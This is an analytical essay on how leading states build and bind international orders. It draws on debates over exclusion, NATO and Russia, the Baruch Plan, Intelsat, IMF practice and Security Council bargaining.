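### Do leaders write the rules against somebody?

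In Ikenberry's account, a leading state thinks mainly about the countries it wants to attract. The political scientist Kyle Lascurettes argues in *Orders of Exclusion* (2020) that it thinks mainly about the country it wants to weaken. On his account, a dominant state seeks new basic rules only when it sees a major new threat to its security or position, and it designs them to weaken that threat. Against a military threat, it favours rules about conduct, such as a ban on conquest. If the rival also has a threatening ideology, it favours membership rules that exclude certain kinds of government.

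Lascurettes examined nine cases from 1648 to the end of the Cold War, including some in which a leader could have changed the rules and did not. He compared his own explanation, exclusion, with three others, which hold that leaders wanted to bind weaker states, spread their own beliefs, or avoid repeating a past disaster. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, he concludes that none of them explains the orders as consistently as exclusion. Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues (2021) discuss the book with Lascurettes in *H-Diplo*, and Ikenberry is one of the reviewers.

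The settlement of 1815 gives Lascurettes some support. In Ikenberry's summary, Lascurettes claims that the Concert protected conservative monarchies against liberal and revolutionary governments. The Troppau Protocol fits this claim, and so does France's admission in 1818, after its monarchy was restored. But Britain rejected the protocol, so if Britain was the leading state, as Ikenberry thinks, the clearest rule of exclusion came from other powers. The ring of stronger states around France was as much Britain's idea as anyone's, but France was an old threat rather than a new one.

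Lascurettes says that Wilson designed much of the League in 1919 in reaction to the Bolshevik Revolution. The reviewer Seva Gunitsky objects that Britain and France cared more about Germany, and that the United States excluded itself. Lascurettes replies that the United States stayed out because Wilson and the Republican senators feared different enemies and so wanted different orders. Lodge and his allies did want to guarantee France against Germany, which supports Lascurettes. But the fight over Article 10 was largely about whether Congress would keep control over going to war, and a shared view of the threat would not have settled that.

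The two explanations are easier to separate in the order of 1945. Roosevelt's government invited the Soviet Union into the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. Ikenberry says its overwhelming goal was to prevent another depression and another collapse of democracy, and Lascurettes accepts that Roosevelt envisioned an inclusive order. His successors turned against the Soviet Union. In 1947 the United States offered Marshall aid to all of Europe, on terms that required joint planning and open accounts, and American officials expected Moscow to refuse. It did, and made its neighbours refuse too. Ikenberry therefore explains the institutions of 1944–5 better, and Lascurettes explains the timing of the deeper commitments that followed.

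His argument explains less about how those commitments worked. The United States could have opposed the Soviet Union without giving Europeans a say in dividing the money or putting German troops under a joint command. Ikenberry asks why other states would not balance against a leader that had shown such hunger for power. Lascurettes concedes that a leader can exclude a rival only if enough other states join it, and that every order mixes both motives. They still disagree over which motive comes first.

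Gunitsky raises a more damaging problem. If new rules are taken as evidence that the leader saw a threat, and an absence of new rules as evidence that it did not, almost any history will fit the theory. To avoid this, a historian has to use evidence other than the rules to establish what officials feared. Lascurettes counts 1989 as a case of low threat and little change. The United States was then the strongest state in the world, its former enemy was collapsing, and it mostly kept and extended the institutions it had.

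### Russia after 1991

American officials had settled their priority in Europe before the Soviet Union broke up. The historian Timothy Sayle, another of the reviewers, reports that the National Security Council staff wrote many papers on what could go wrong if the United States left. Lascurettes thinks the lesson of the two world wars was to integrate a defeated enemy. Sayle answers that the officials thought the lesson was to integrate Germany, which was already an ally.

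In February 1990 Secretary of State James Baker asked Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, or one tied to it with assurances that NATO's jurisdiction would not move east. Baker was presenting the binding of an ally as a way to reassure an outsider. Gorbachev replied that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable. The treaty on German unity, signed that September, kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany but did not mention the countries beyond it. Russian and Western officials have argued ever since about whether Baker made a wider promise.

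Russia did join shared institutions. It inherited the Soviet seat on the Security Council, joined the IMF in 1992 and took part in meetings of the leading industrial countries. In 1997 it signed an agreement with NATO that created a joint council for consultation but gave neither side a veto over the other's decisions. NATO also said it had no intention of placing nuclear weapons in new member states.

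In March 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO. Twelve days later the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorisation from the Security Council, where Russia would have used its veto. Russia suspended its work in the NATO-Russia joint council, where NATO only had to consult it. Russia could reasonably conclude that neither institution would protect its interests in a dispute the allies cared enough about.

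NATO and Russia set up a new council in 2002. Seven more countries joined the alliance in 2004, including the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. In April 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, but set no date and gave them no security guarantee in the meantime. Russia invaded Georgia that August, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and tried to conquer the rest of the country in 2022.

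Some critics blame enlargement. George Kennan warned in 1997 that it would be the most fateful error in American policy since the Cold War because it would inflame Russian nationalism. In his introduction to the debate, Shifrinson describes how steps that one side takes for its own security can frighten the other into arming, and exclusion from an order may have the same effect. The 2008 declaration was an especially bad way to treat an outsider because it announced a future threat to Russia while leaving the two candidates undefended.

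There is also strong evidence that NATO was not the main cause. Ukraine had adopted a policy in 2010 of staying out of military alliances, and the crisis of 2013–14 began over a trade agreement with the European Union. Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, Moscow responded far more mildly, though its army was then busy in Ukraine. The governments of Eastern Europe had asked to join because they feared Russia, and the later invasions make that fear look reasonable. Enlargement probably worsened relations, but Russia also had ambitions in Ukraine that a promise about NATO might not have satisfied.

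Russia could have had a real voice in NATO only as a member. But NATO decides by consensus, so Russia could then have blocked the defence of Poland, and Poland had joined to be defended. Castlereagh and Metternich had an easier task with France. They needed the agreement of only a few governments, France's smaller neighbours had no vote, and the victors could renew their alliance against France while admitting it to their meetings.

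### What each side can withhold

A leading state can pressure an ally by threatening to delay weapons, cut aid or, as a last resort, leave. The ally can withhold bases and troops, or threaten trouble as Rhee did, but it risks losing its protector if it goes too far. A rival doesn't rely on the leader for defense. The leader can deny it loans, trade or a seat at meetings, but a government can do without these if something else matters more to it, and a large country can often find other partners.

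Allies can also get by with less trust. A common enemy gives both sides a reason to keep their promises even when they dislike each other. Rivals lack that reason, and anything one learns inside a joint organisation may help it in a later war. Rivals have therefore had more success with narrow agreements that each side can check. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors watch. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying Russia had built a forbidden missile.

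The two kinds of binding can also conflict, because allies and rivals want different promises from the leader. An ally that fears abandonment wants the leader's troops to come closer and stay, while a rival wants them to keep away. A pact can still reassure an outsider if it limits what the allies can do. In notes exchanged with the United States in 1954, Taiwan agreed to use force only by joint agreement, except in self-defence. This lowered the risk that Taiwan would attack the mainland, but the alliance also made it much harder for China to take Taiwan. West Germany's promises of 1954 should likewise have eased Soviet fears of a German attack. Moscow still formed the Warsaw Pact within days of West Germany's entry into NATO, because German soldiers now strengthened an opposing alliance.

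### When each kind has worked

Leading states have controlled allies best when the ally badly needed protection, had nowhere else to get it and believed that the leader might refuse to help with a reckless war. West Germany met these conditions throughout the Cold War, and Taiwan largely did in the 1950s. Austria-Hungary met them in 1888 but not in 1914, when Germany had few other allies and feared losing it. Leaders could control allies without giving them a vote, as with South Korea and Taiwan, but giving postwar Germany a vote helped make the restraints on it acceptable to the Germans and their neighbours.

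Success in binding a rival has depended more on what its government already wanted. France's restored king owed his throne to the victors and had much to gain from recognition. By 1987 Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. In both cases the other side also maintained defenses, through an alliance against France and NATO's remaining forces in Europe. Germany joined the League in 1926 because its government hoped to improve its position by negotiation, and a later government without that hope left in 1933. None of these cases shows shared rules restraining a rival determined to take territory and expecting to succeed.

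## Have leading states shared a decisive technology before?

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in the early 1960s it had a long lead in communications satellites. Both times, American officials proposed a joint international system while their country was still ahead. The Soviet Union refused the atomic energy plan. The Americans offered the satellite plan mainly to allies, who accepted it, and the resulting organisation lasted until 2001. Britain had helped build the bomb, but in 1946 Congress cut off its access to American atomic information.

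### Four years or twenty

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed the American government's wartime science, advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up in atomic weapons within four years. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), in December 1944 Stimson wanted a large concession from Moscow, such as more freedom inside the Soviet Union, before sharing any atomic information. By September 1945 he had decided that Moscow would never agree to one.

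In a memorandum to Truman dated 11 September, Stimson proposed a direct approach to the Soviet Union, with British support. All three countries would stop work on bombs. The United States would lock up its existing bombs, and nobody would use one unless all three agreed. The West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Stimson wrote that it mattered less whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether it was a willing partner when it did.

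Stimson wanted the United States to accept limits while it still led because he expected that lead to end. This is clearer evidence of the investment motive Ikenberry describes than the settlements of 1815 or 1945. But Stimson proposed no inspections or penalties, and when the cabinet discussed his memorandum, in the month he retired, some members thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb itself.

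General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 percent of output. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough good ore, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Truman accepted Groves's view. The forecast mattered a great deal because a government that expects to lead for twenty years has less reason to accept limits than one that expects to lead for four, yet few people could check it.

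### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

US Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. When it did not, he turned to cooperation, and in December 1945 the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. They had a veto there, whereas most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

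Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then his deputy, to work out an American policy. Its consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, followed the ideas of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and finished their report in March 1946. They did not believe that inspectors could police governments that still ran their own uranium mines and plants for making bomb-grade material. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the mines and run every dangerous plant. Governments could build power stations under its licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no government would gain a large lead if the system collapsed and each seized the plants on its own soil.

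This would have bound the United States more deeply than anything it signed in the 1940s. In the river example, it would be like Norra giving its dam to the commission, which would also build dams in Velm and Osk. The plan also had a technical weakness. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Groves and several scientists immediately doubted that this would work, and later experience proved them right.

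Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch spoke to the new commission on 14 June 1946. His version kept the Authority but gave private companies a larger part in mining and refining. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had left out punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviets, but Baruch demanded swift and certain penalties. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted a simple majority to decide on them, with no veto for the great powers. In both versions, the United States would give up its bombs last. Baruch said it would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the whole system was working, including the penalties.

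The negotiators came to argue mainly about the veto, though it probably mattered less than they thought. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the Security Council's rules. Baruch's proposal would have removed the American veto too, but the United States could expect to win most votes. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

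### The order of the steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan of his own. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Governments would discuss how to verify compliance only after the ban was in force.

| Proposal | What would happen first | What would happen last | Who would lose most if the process stopped halfway |
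|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | All three powers stop work on bombs | No later stage, and no inspections | The United States, which could not check on the others |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Countries share information and the Authority takes over raw materials | The United States hands over its bombs | The Soviet Union |
| Baruch, June 1946 | The Authority surveys uranium resources, including Soviet ones | The United States stops making bombs and gives up its stockpile | The Soviet Union |
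| Gromyko, June 1946 | The United States destroys its bombs | Governments consider how to check compliance | The United States |

Baruch's sequence of steps would have let the Americans learn about Soviet uranium, then quit the plan and keep their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have given up their only advantage before anyone could find out whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

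It was hard to find a sequence of steps that was fair to both sides because inspection was dangerous. A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would have given American bombers a list of targets. Inspectors in the United States would have learned how few bombs it had. In January 1946, American planners drew up an attack that called for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Even the last stage would not have made the two countries equal, because the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviets would have promised never to learn.

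### Was the offer sincere, and could Stalin have accepted it?

In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* described the proposal as an "early, serious attempt" at control, while the Department of Energy calls the negotiations "a debate in name only". "Serious" fits the work of Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, who by all accounts believed in their plan, but the Department of Energy's description fits what happened from June onwards. Baruch's team thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Truman had been interested early in 1946 but gave up as quarrels with Moscow over Iran and Turkey grew. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of the year his administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. A leading state risks little by making an offer it expects the other side to refuse, and it can still blame that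 side for refusing.

The Soviet government was no more committed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection.

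Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, support the same conclusion. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Molotov reported in November 1946 that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding a call for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. The change improved the Soviet Union's public position, but it could still have used its veto to block any inspectors it disliked. On 31 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

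Gromyko's recollection is late evidence, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. They think that would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two evenly matched powers. So the order of the steps probably did not cause the failure, but it gave Moscow a good public reason to refuse. It also meant the Americans never risked enough to find out whether Stalin would have accepted a fairer deal.

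Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly for preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Several air force generals favoured it. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic plants. The government had too few bombs for this, 13 at the end of 1947, and did not know where to aim them. Soviet armies could also have overrun Western Europe in reply. Many officials saw no hurry because they expected the lead to last, so Groves's estimate of twenty years weakened the case for preventive war as well as the case for sharing control. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American one, as Bush and Conant had warned.

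### Britain and Canada

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, on 1 August 1946, while the United Nations was discussing Baruch's plan. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission and barred American officials from giving other countries, including allies, information about making bombs or the material for them. Officials could not even exchange information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

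Britain started the first serious bomb project, then moved its scientists into the American one. Canada supplied uranium and housed a joint laboratory. In the 1943 Quebec Agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1944 they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. The British government relied on these promises when it stopped working alone.

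The promises were secret. McMahon later said he had not known of the Quebec agreement, and Truman ignored the 1944 agreement once he learned of it. Ikenberry expects democracies' promises to be credible because outsiders can watch the debates over them. Congress had not debated these promises, so no senator had a reason to defend them. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke in February 1946, had also made legislators more anxious about secrets.

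In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without American help. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, Britain gave up its right of consent over American use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information. The Americans wanted Britain's share of the uranium ore at the time. Talks on closer cooperation ended in 1950, after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed Manhattan Project secrets to Moscow. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952.

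### Sharing after the monopoly

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower returned to the idea of an international atomic body. By then the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. He proposed that the governments with nuclear material put some of it into a common store, from which an international agency would supply other countries for power, farming and medicine. Congress relaxed the McMahon Act in 1954 to allow civilian cooperation, and the United States signed agreements with dozens of governments, many of which wanted research reactors.

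The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in Vienna in 1957, was much weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. It did not own the world's mines or run its dangerous plants, and its common store of nuclear material never became important because governments preferred to buy directly from the Americans. Its inspectors checked that countries were not diverting material they had promised to use peacefully. The agency could report a violation to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members could veto any penalty, as Gromyko had wanted. The United States did not have to put its own weapons plants under inspection.

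Atoms for Peace shared the benefits of nuclear technology, with limits on the recipients but hardly any on the United States. Its checks were too weak to keep all the benefits peaceful. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water.

The United States began sharing weapons information with Britain again in 1958. Congress amended the law to let an ally receive bomb designs if it had already made substantial progress on its own, which in practice meant Britain. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had made American officials keener to pool research. The two governments signed a defence agreement that July and have renewed it since. The United States had waited twelve years, until it had much less left to protect from Britain, and the British had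 spent those years repeating work the two countries had once done together.

### Why the United States wanted a joint satellite system

Sputnik also led to the American offer on satellites. The Soviet Union put the first man into space in April 1961, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites, a field in which the Americans were ahead. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reconstructs what followed in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

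Kennedy's government wanted to bring satellite communications to developing countries before the Soviets did, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building the system alone. AT&T planned to use medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so each country would have needed expensive ground stations to track them. The company also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, because most traffic ran between the United States and Europe. Officials preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to build a global system with other countries.

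No ally had demanded the plan, which Kennedy announced in May 1961 and Congress wrote into law the next year, before the government had discussed it with any other country. European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a group for the best terms they could get. Yet the Americans needed other countries' consent, because a telephone network is useless without a station at the other end of the call, and governments had to agree on which radio frequencies to reserve.

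### How the American share of Intelsat fell

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement that set up the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. Members put up the capital and received a return on it, along with access to the technology. Their votes depended on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Calls between the American mainland and Hawaii counted, which helped give the United States just over 60 percent of the votes. New members could hold no more than 17 percent between them, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent.

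The United States needed another 12.5 percent of the votes in Intelsat to make fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent together, so at least one European member had to agree. For decisions about contracts, budgets, launches and the satellites themselves, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after sixty days, which the three non-European allies could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them for good, and the United States still could not act alone. Members made most decisions unanimously. Comsat ran the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

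The Europeans accepted these terms because the agreement promised a new negotiation. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. In Ikenberry's theory, a leading state gives up some freedom early to keep influence later, but here the Americans gave up some later influence to gain early control. They still kept some lasting influence, because Comsat's early choices, including the type of satellite, were hard to reverse.

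The members signed the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) after two years of talks, and it took effect in 1973. It created an assembly in which every state had one vote. On the governing board, each member's votes depended on its investment share, which followed its use of the satellites. Forethought notes that the United States could hold no more than 40 percent of the board's votes. Comsat had lost management of the system by 1979. As other countries sent more calls by satellite, the American investment share fell to around a fifth by the mid-1990s.

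The United States had another source of control, because the Europeans depended on it to launch their satellites. When France and Germany wanted to launch their own satellite, Symphonie, the Americans agreed only if the two countries did not use it commercially. Symphonie was launched in 1974. The condition protected Intelsat in the short run, but it also gave European governments a reason to stop depending on American launches and helped persuade them to develop the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

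The United States then weakened Intelsat, which it had founded. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it on international routes. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and took much of the telephone business. After the Cold War ended, the American government also had less reason to support a system it had designed partly to win over poorer countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, 37 years after its founding and 28 years after the American majority ended. The investment in it had bound the United States only as long as the United States still wanted a single system.

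### What separated the two cases

The most obvious difference was military. A government that gave up its atomic bombs could lose a war as a result, but sharing Intelsat carried less military risk because the American armed forces built separate satellites for their secret messages. The 1971 agreement also excluded military purposes from the specialised services that Intelsat could offer. Most of what the Americans shared through Intelsat was a business, and a bad outcome would have meant losing money and prestige.

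The choice of partner does not fully explain when the United States shared sensitive atomic knowledge, because Britain was its closest ally in 1946 and lost access anyway. Being an ally did help in 1958, when the Soviet Union received no comparable offer, but by then Britain also had its own bomb. The United States shared this knowledge when it needed something from the other country or had little left to lose by sharing. It needed British scientists and uranium in 1943 and wanted the ore again in 1948, but Congress saw no such need in 1946.

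The same explanation covers Intelsat. The United States could not sell satellite calls to Brazil without a ground station there, so other governments had bargaining power from the start. It also kept a majority of the votes for nine years and risked at most a smaller share of a growing business. By contrast, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan asked it to hand over the bomb to a body it might not control. Forethought, which offers Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence, concedes that military uses would make the United States less willing to share that technology.

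## Do institutions really restrain the strongest state?

The United States founded Intelsat and later let American companies compete with it. Ikenberry's critics think a leading state will treat any institution this way, respecting the rules only while they suit it. They also doubt that weaker states' consent proves much, or that you can tell from the written rules who is in charge.

### Can an institution bind the state that built it?

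In his review of *After Victory*, Schweller argues that a strong state can use an institution it controls to bind weaker members but will not be bound itself, and that an institution independent of the strong state lacks the power to bind it. *Institutionalized Disagreement* is a 2002 journal exchange of letters about the review, in which Jervis, Nau and Schweller debate his claim that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states".

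The objection is serious because nobody outside the United States can hold an American government to international rules the way people inside it can enforce the constitution. A president who ignores a court may find that officials, soldiers and voters side with the court. Schweller therefore attributes the calm of the 1990s to American intentions. He says the other industrial democracies did not fear the United States because it had little history of greedy expansion and shared their goals. On this view, NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse, Ikenberry's main evidence, resulted from good relations among its members.

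Robert Jervis concedes that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. He argues that they work earlier, by shaping what leaders want and what tools they have. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, largely because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group met many of its needs for security and status, so later German governments had no such weapons at their disposal. GATT increased trade, which created more supporters of trade, and it got governments used to a mild form of adjudication. Both effects helped lead to the World Trade Organization.

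These mechanisms are plausible, but Jervis's best example is Germany, one of the bound allies. He admits that the United States is powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence, and that this helps make Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

Schweller replies that Jervis's claim is very hard to disprove, because whenever a government breaks a rule, a defender of institutions can say that it would have broken more without them. He proposes testing whether states break the rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines, which should happen if institutions shape what states want. If states break the rules more often as it declines, the long-run effects that Jervis describes are small or illusory. Nobody could run this test in 2002, when the United States was at its strongest.

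The political scientist Henry Nau criticises both sides. Ikenberry finds that binding orders appear where the gap in power is large and the states are democracies, so Nau concludes that power and the type of state are the main causes and that the institutions depend on them. The Soviet Union also built extensive institutions in Eastern Europe, which collapsed when it did. In Nau's view, the Western order is stable because its members share standards for the legitimate use of force, and "all bets are off" if those identities change. Schweller doubts that identity predicts much, since the United States was a democracy both when it was isolationist and protectionist and when it promoted alliances and free trade.

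### What does joining prove?

Ikenberry takes weaker states' willingness to join as a sign that the leader has offered them something worth having. Lloyd Gruber disagrees. His *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that some members of an international regime are made worse off by it but stay anyway, because the winners have "go-it-alone power". Many of the winners would still benefit if the losers left. He develops the argument using European monetary union and NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

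The river example shows how this can happen. Suppose Osk's access to the river is worth 10 a year before any commission exists. Norra and Velm then set up a commission without Osk and divide the summer flow between them. Osk's access is now worth 4 if it stays out and 7 if it joins on their terms. Osk will sign without being threatened, because joining is better than being left out, but it will still be 3 a year worse off than before the commission existed. Its signature therefore doesn't prove that it benefits from the commission.

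The founding of the United Nations fits Gruber's argument well. The small countries that had protested against the great powers' veto signed the Charter anyway, because staying outside an organisation that all the great powers had joined would have been worse.

The argument fits other postwar agreements less well. The European governments that joined NATO in 1949 had wanted a stronger American commitment than they got, and the Eastern European governments that joined later had asked to join. States do not usually seek out a regime that harms them. A leader also has little go-it-alone power when it needs its partners, as the United States needed foreign ground stations for its satellites. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* credits Gruber with new insights into why states join such bodies, but rejects his explanation of why institutions have multiplied and balancing has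 declined.

A historian can apply Gruber's argument by finding out what the weaker states wanted before the leader acted. Their consent is good evidence of a fair bargain if they had sought the institution, but it is evidence of the leader's power if they preferred the old situation and joined after it was gone.

### How much was the United States constrained after 1991?

In 2002 Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who disliked George W. Bush's foreign policy, urged the United States to practise "restraint and magnanimity". When critics asked why it should, the two scholars began a paper to show that most theories of international relations identify strong outside limits on American power. They never finished it, because they kept failing to find those limits.

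*World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2008) examines four possible constraints on American security policy: a coalition of other great powers, dependence on the world economy, the need for a good reputation inside institutions, and the need to follow rules in order to seem legitimate. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that none of them constrained the United States much. Scholars had developed their theories of these constraints from periods with two or more great powers, and Brooks and Wohlforth think the constraints stop working once one state's share of power passes a certain threshold.

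If they are right, institutions restrain a leading state least when it is furthest ahead, which is when weaker states most want protection. Ikenberry's leader would then give up very little at its peak, and weaker states would be accepting a promise that becomes reliable only as the leader grows weaker and they need it less.

Their method limits how far this conclusion applies. They study security policy, where governments are least willing to give up their freedom of action, and leave out trade rules. They also consider only constraints from outside the country, so they miss the domestic groups that, in Ikenberry's account, make it hard for a founding state to leave an institution. Domestic politics can also push a government to leave, however.

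Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that institutions bind a leading state, but they accept that it benefits from investing in them. *Magnifying American Power* (Wilson Quarterly, 2009) summarises their later argument that international institutions channel American power and make the country safer, though many are outdated holdovers from the mid-twentieth century.

### Who runs the IMF?

Randall Stone studied how the IMF, which Ikenberry cites as an example of restraint, works in practice. The United States has about 17 percent of the votes and often gets what it wants without using them.

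According to *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008), the IMF's managing director negotiates a loan with the borrowing country and puts it to the board, which cannot amend it and almost always approves it unanimously. A government that wants to change the terms therefore has to influence them before the board meets. Most board members never take part in the negotiations, and the Fund's internal rules keep the negotiating papers from them. The American member, however, routinely interviews the heads of Fund missions to Latin America before and after they travel. During the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea, senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the talks. The Fund's location in Washington makes this involvement easier.

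Stone used the Fund's records on 96 countries that borrowed between 1992 and 2002 to test how far this influence went. The Fund attaches conditions to its loans, such as limits on public debt or the sale of state companies. Stone sorted these conditions into nineteen categories and counted how many categories applied each time the Fund reviewed a country's progress. In an average month, six applied. He also estimated each borrower's bargaining power from which countries had entered programmes and when.

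He found that American influence reduced the number of conditions only for countries that were both important to the United States and in serious trouble. An important country that could manage without the money had no reason to ask Washington for a favour. Elsewhere, the Fund's staff set the terms themselves and adapted them to local politics. They did not take advantage of desperate borrowers by adding more conditions.

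The study counts categories of conditions, so it does not measure how harsh each condition was. It may also miss US influence when staff guess what Washington wants and act on it without any visible pressure. Still, the results fit a Fund that follows its written rules on most loans, with the United States overriding them when it cares enough.

Stone thinks the other rich countries tolerate this because it gives the United States a reason to keep using the Fund. If the Americans had to obey the formal rules every time, they would do more lending outside it. But other members will tolerate only so many exceptions, and by 2008 Stone saw growing evidence that the United States had gone too far. He finds a similar mix of formal and informal rules at the World Trade Organization and in the European Union. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he writes that informal arrangements mainly serve powerful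 states, while formal rules are generally there to protect the weak.

This limits how far Ikenberry's theory applies. Stone writes that countries with good alternatives outside an institution cannot commit to obey rules that hurt them when they feel strongly about the result. A weaker state that joins gets real protection in ordinary disputes, but it should expect much less in the few that matter most to the leading state.

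### Bargaining with a state that can leave the room

The political scientist Erik Voeten has modelled bargaining in the Security Council when the leading state can act without the Council's approval. The simple version below uses the same idea with invented numbers.

In a simple model, possible responses to a crisis range from 0, doing nothing, to 100, the war that the leading state wants. Another permanent member, which has a veto, prefers a response of 20. Each government judges an outcome by its distance from what it wants. If the leading state could act only through the Council, the other member would veto anything above 40, because it would prefer doing nothing.

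If the leading state can go to war alone, but loses an extra 30 by doing so, then going alone leaves it as well off as an approved response of 70. It will refuse anything lower. The other member knows that a veto will lead to 100, so it should accept any response from 70 upwards. It may end up voting for 70, which it likes much less than doing nothing. As in Gruber's argument, the vote looks like agreement but partly reflects the threat to go alone.

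The Council has still had some effect, since the leading state may settle for 70 when it wanted 100. In this model, an institution can move the leading state by no more than the state would lose by acting without it. If it would lose only 5, it would accept nothing below 95.

Both sides also need to know what going to war would cost the leading state. Suppose the other member believes the cost is 60 when it is actually 30. It will offer 40, expecting the leading state to accept, but the leading state will go to war, which is the outcome the other member most wanted to avoid.

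The dispute over Iraq followed a similar path. In November 2002 the Council voted 15 to 0 to give Iraq a final chance to disarm and warned it of serious consequences. The resolution was a compromise in which the United States got tougher inspections, and France and Russia got wording that did not automatically authorise war. Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed another resolution to open the way to an invasion. France said it would veto it, the sponsors withdrew it in March, and the invasion began days later. French leaders may have overestimated how much the Americans would lose by acting alone. They may also have known the war was coming and preferred to be on record against it, a motive the model does not include.

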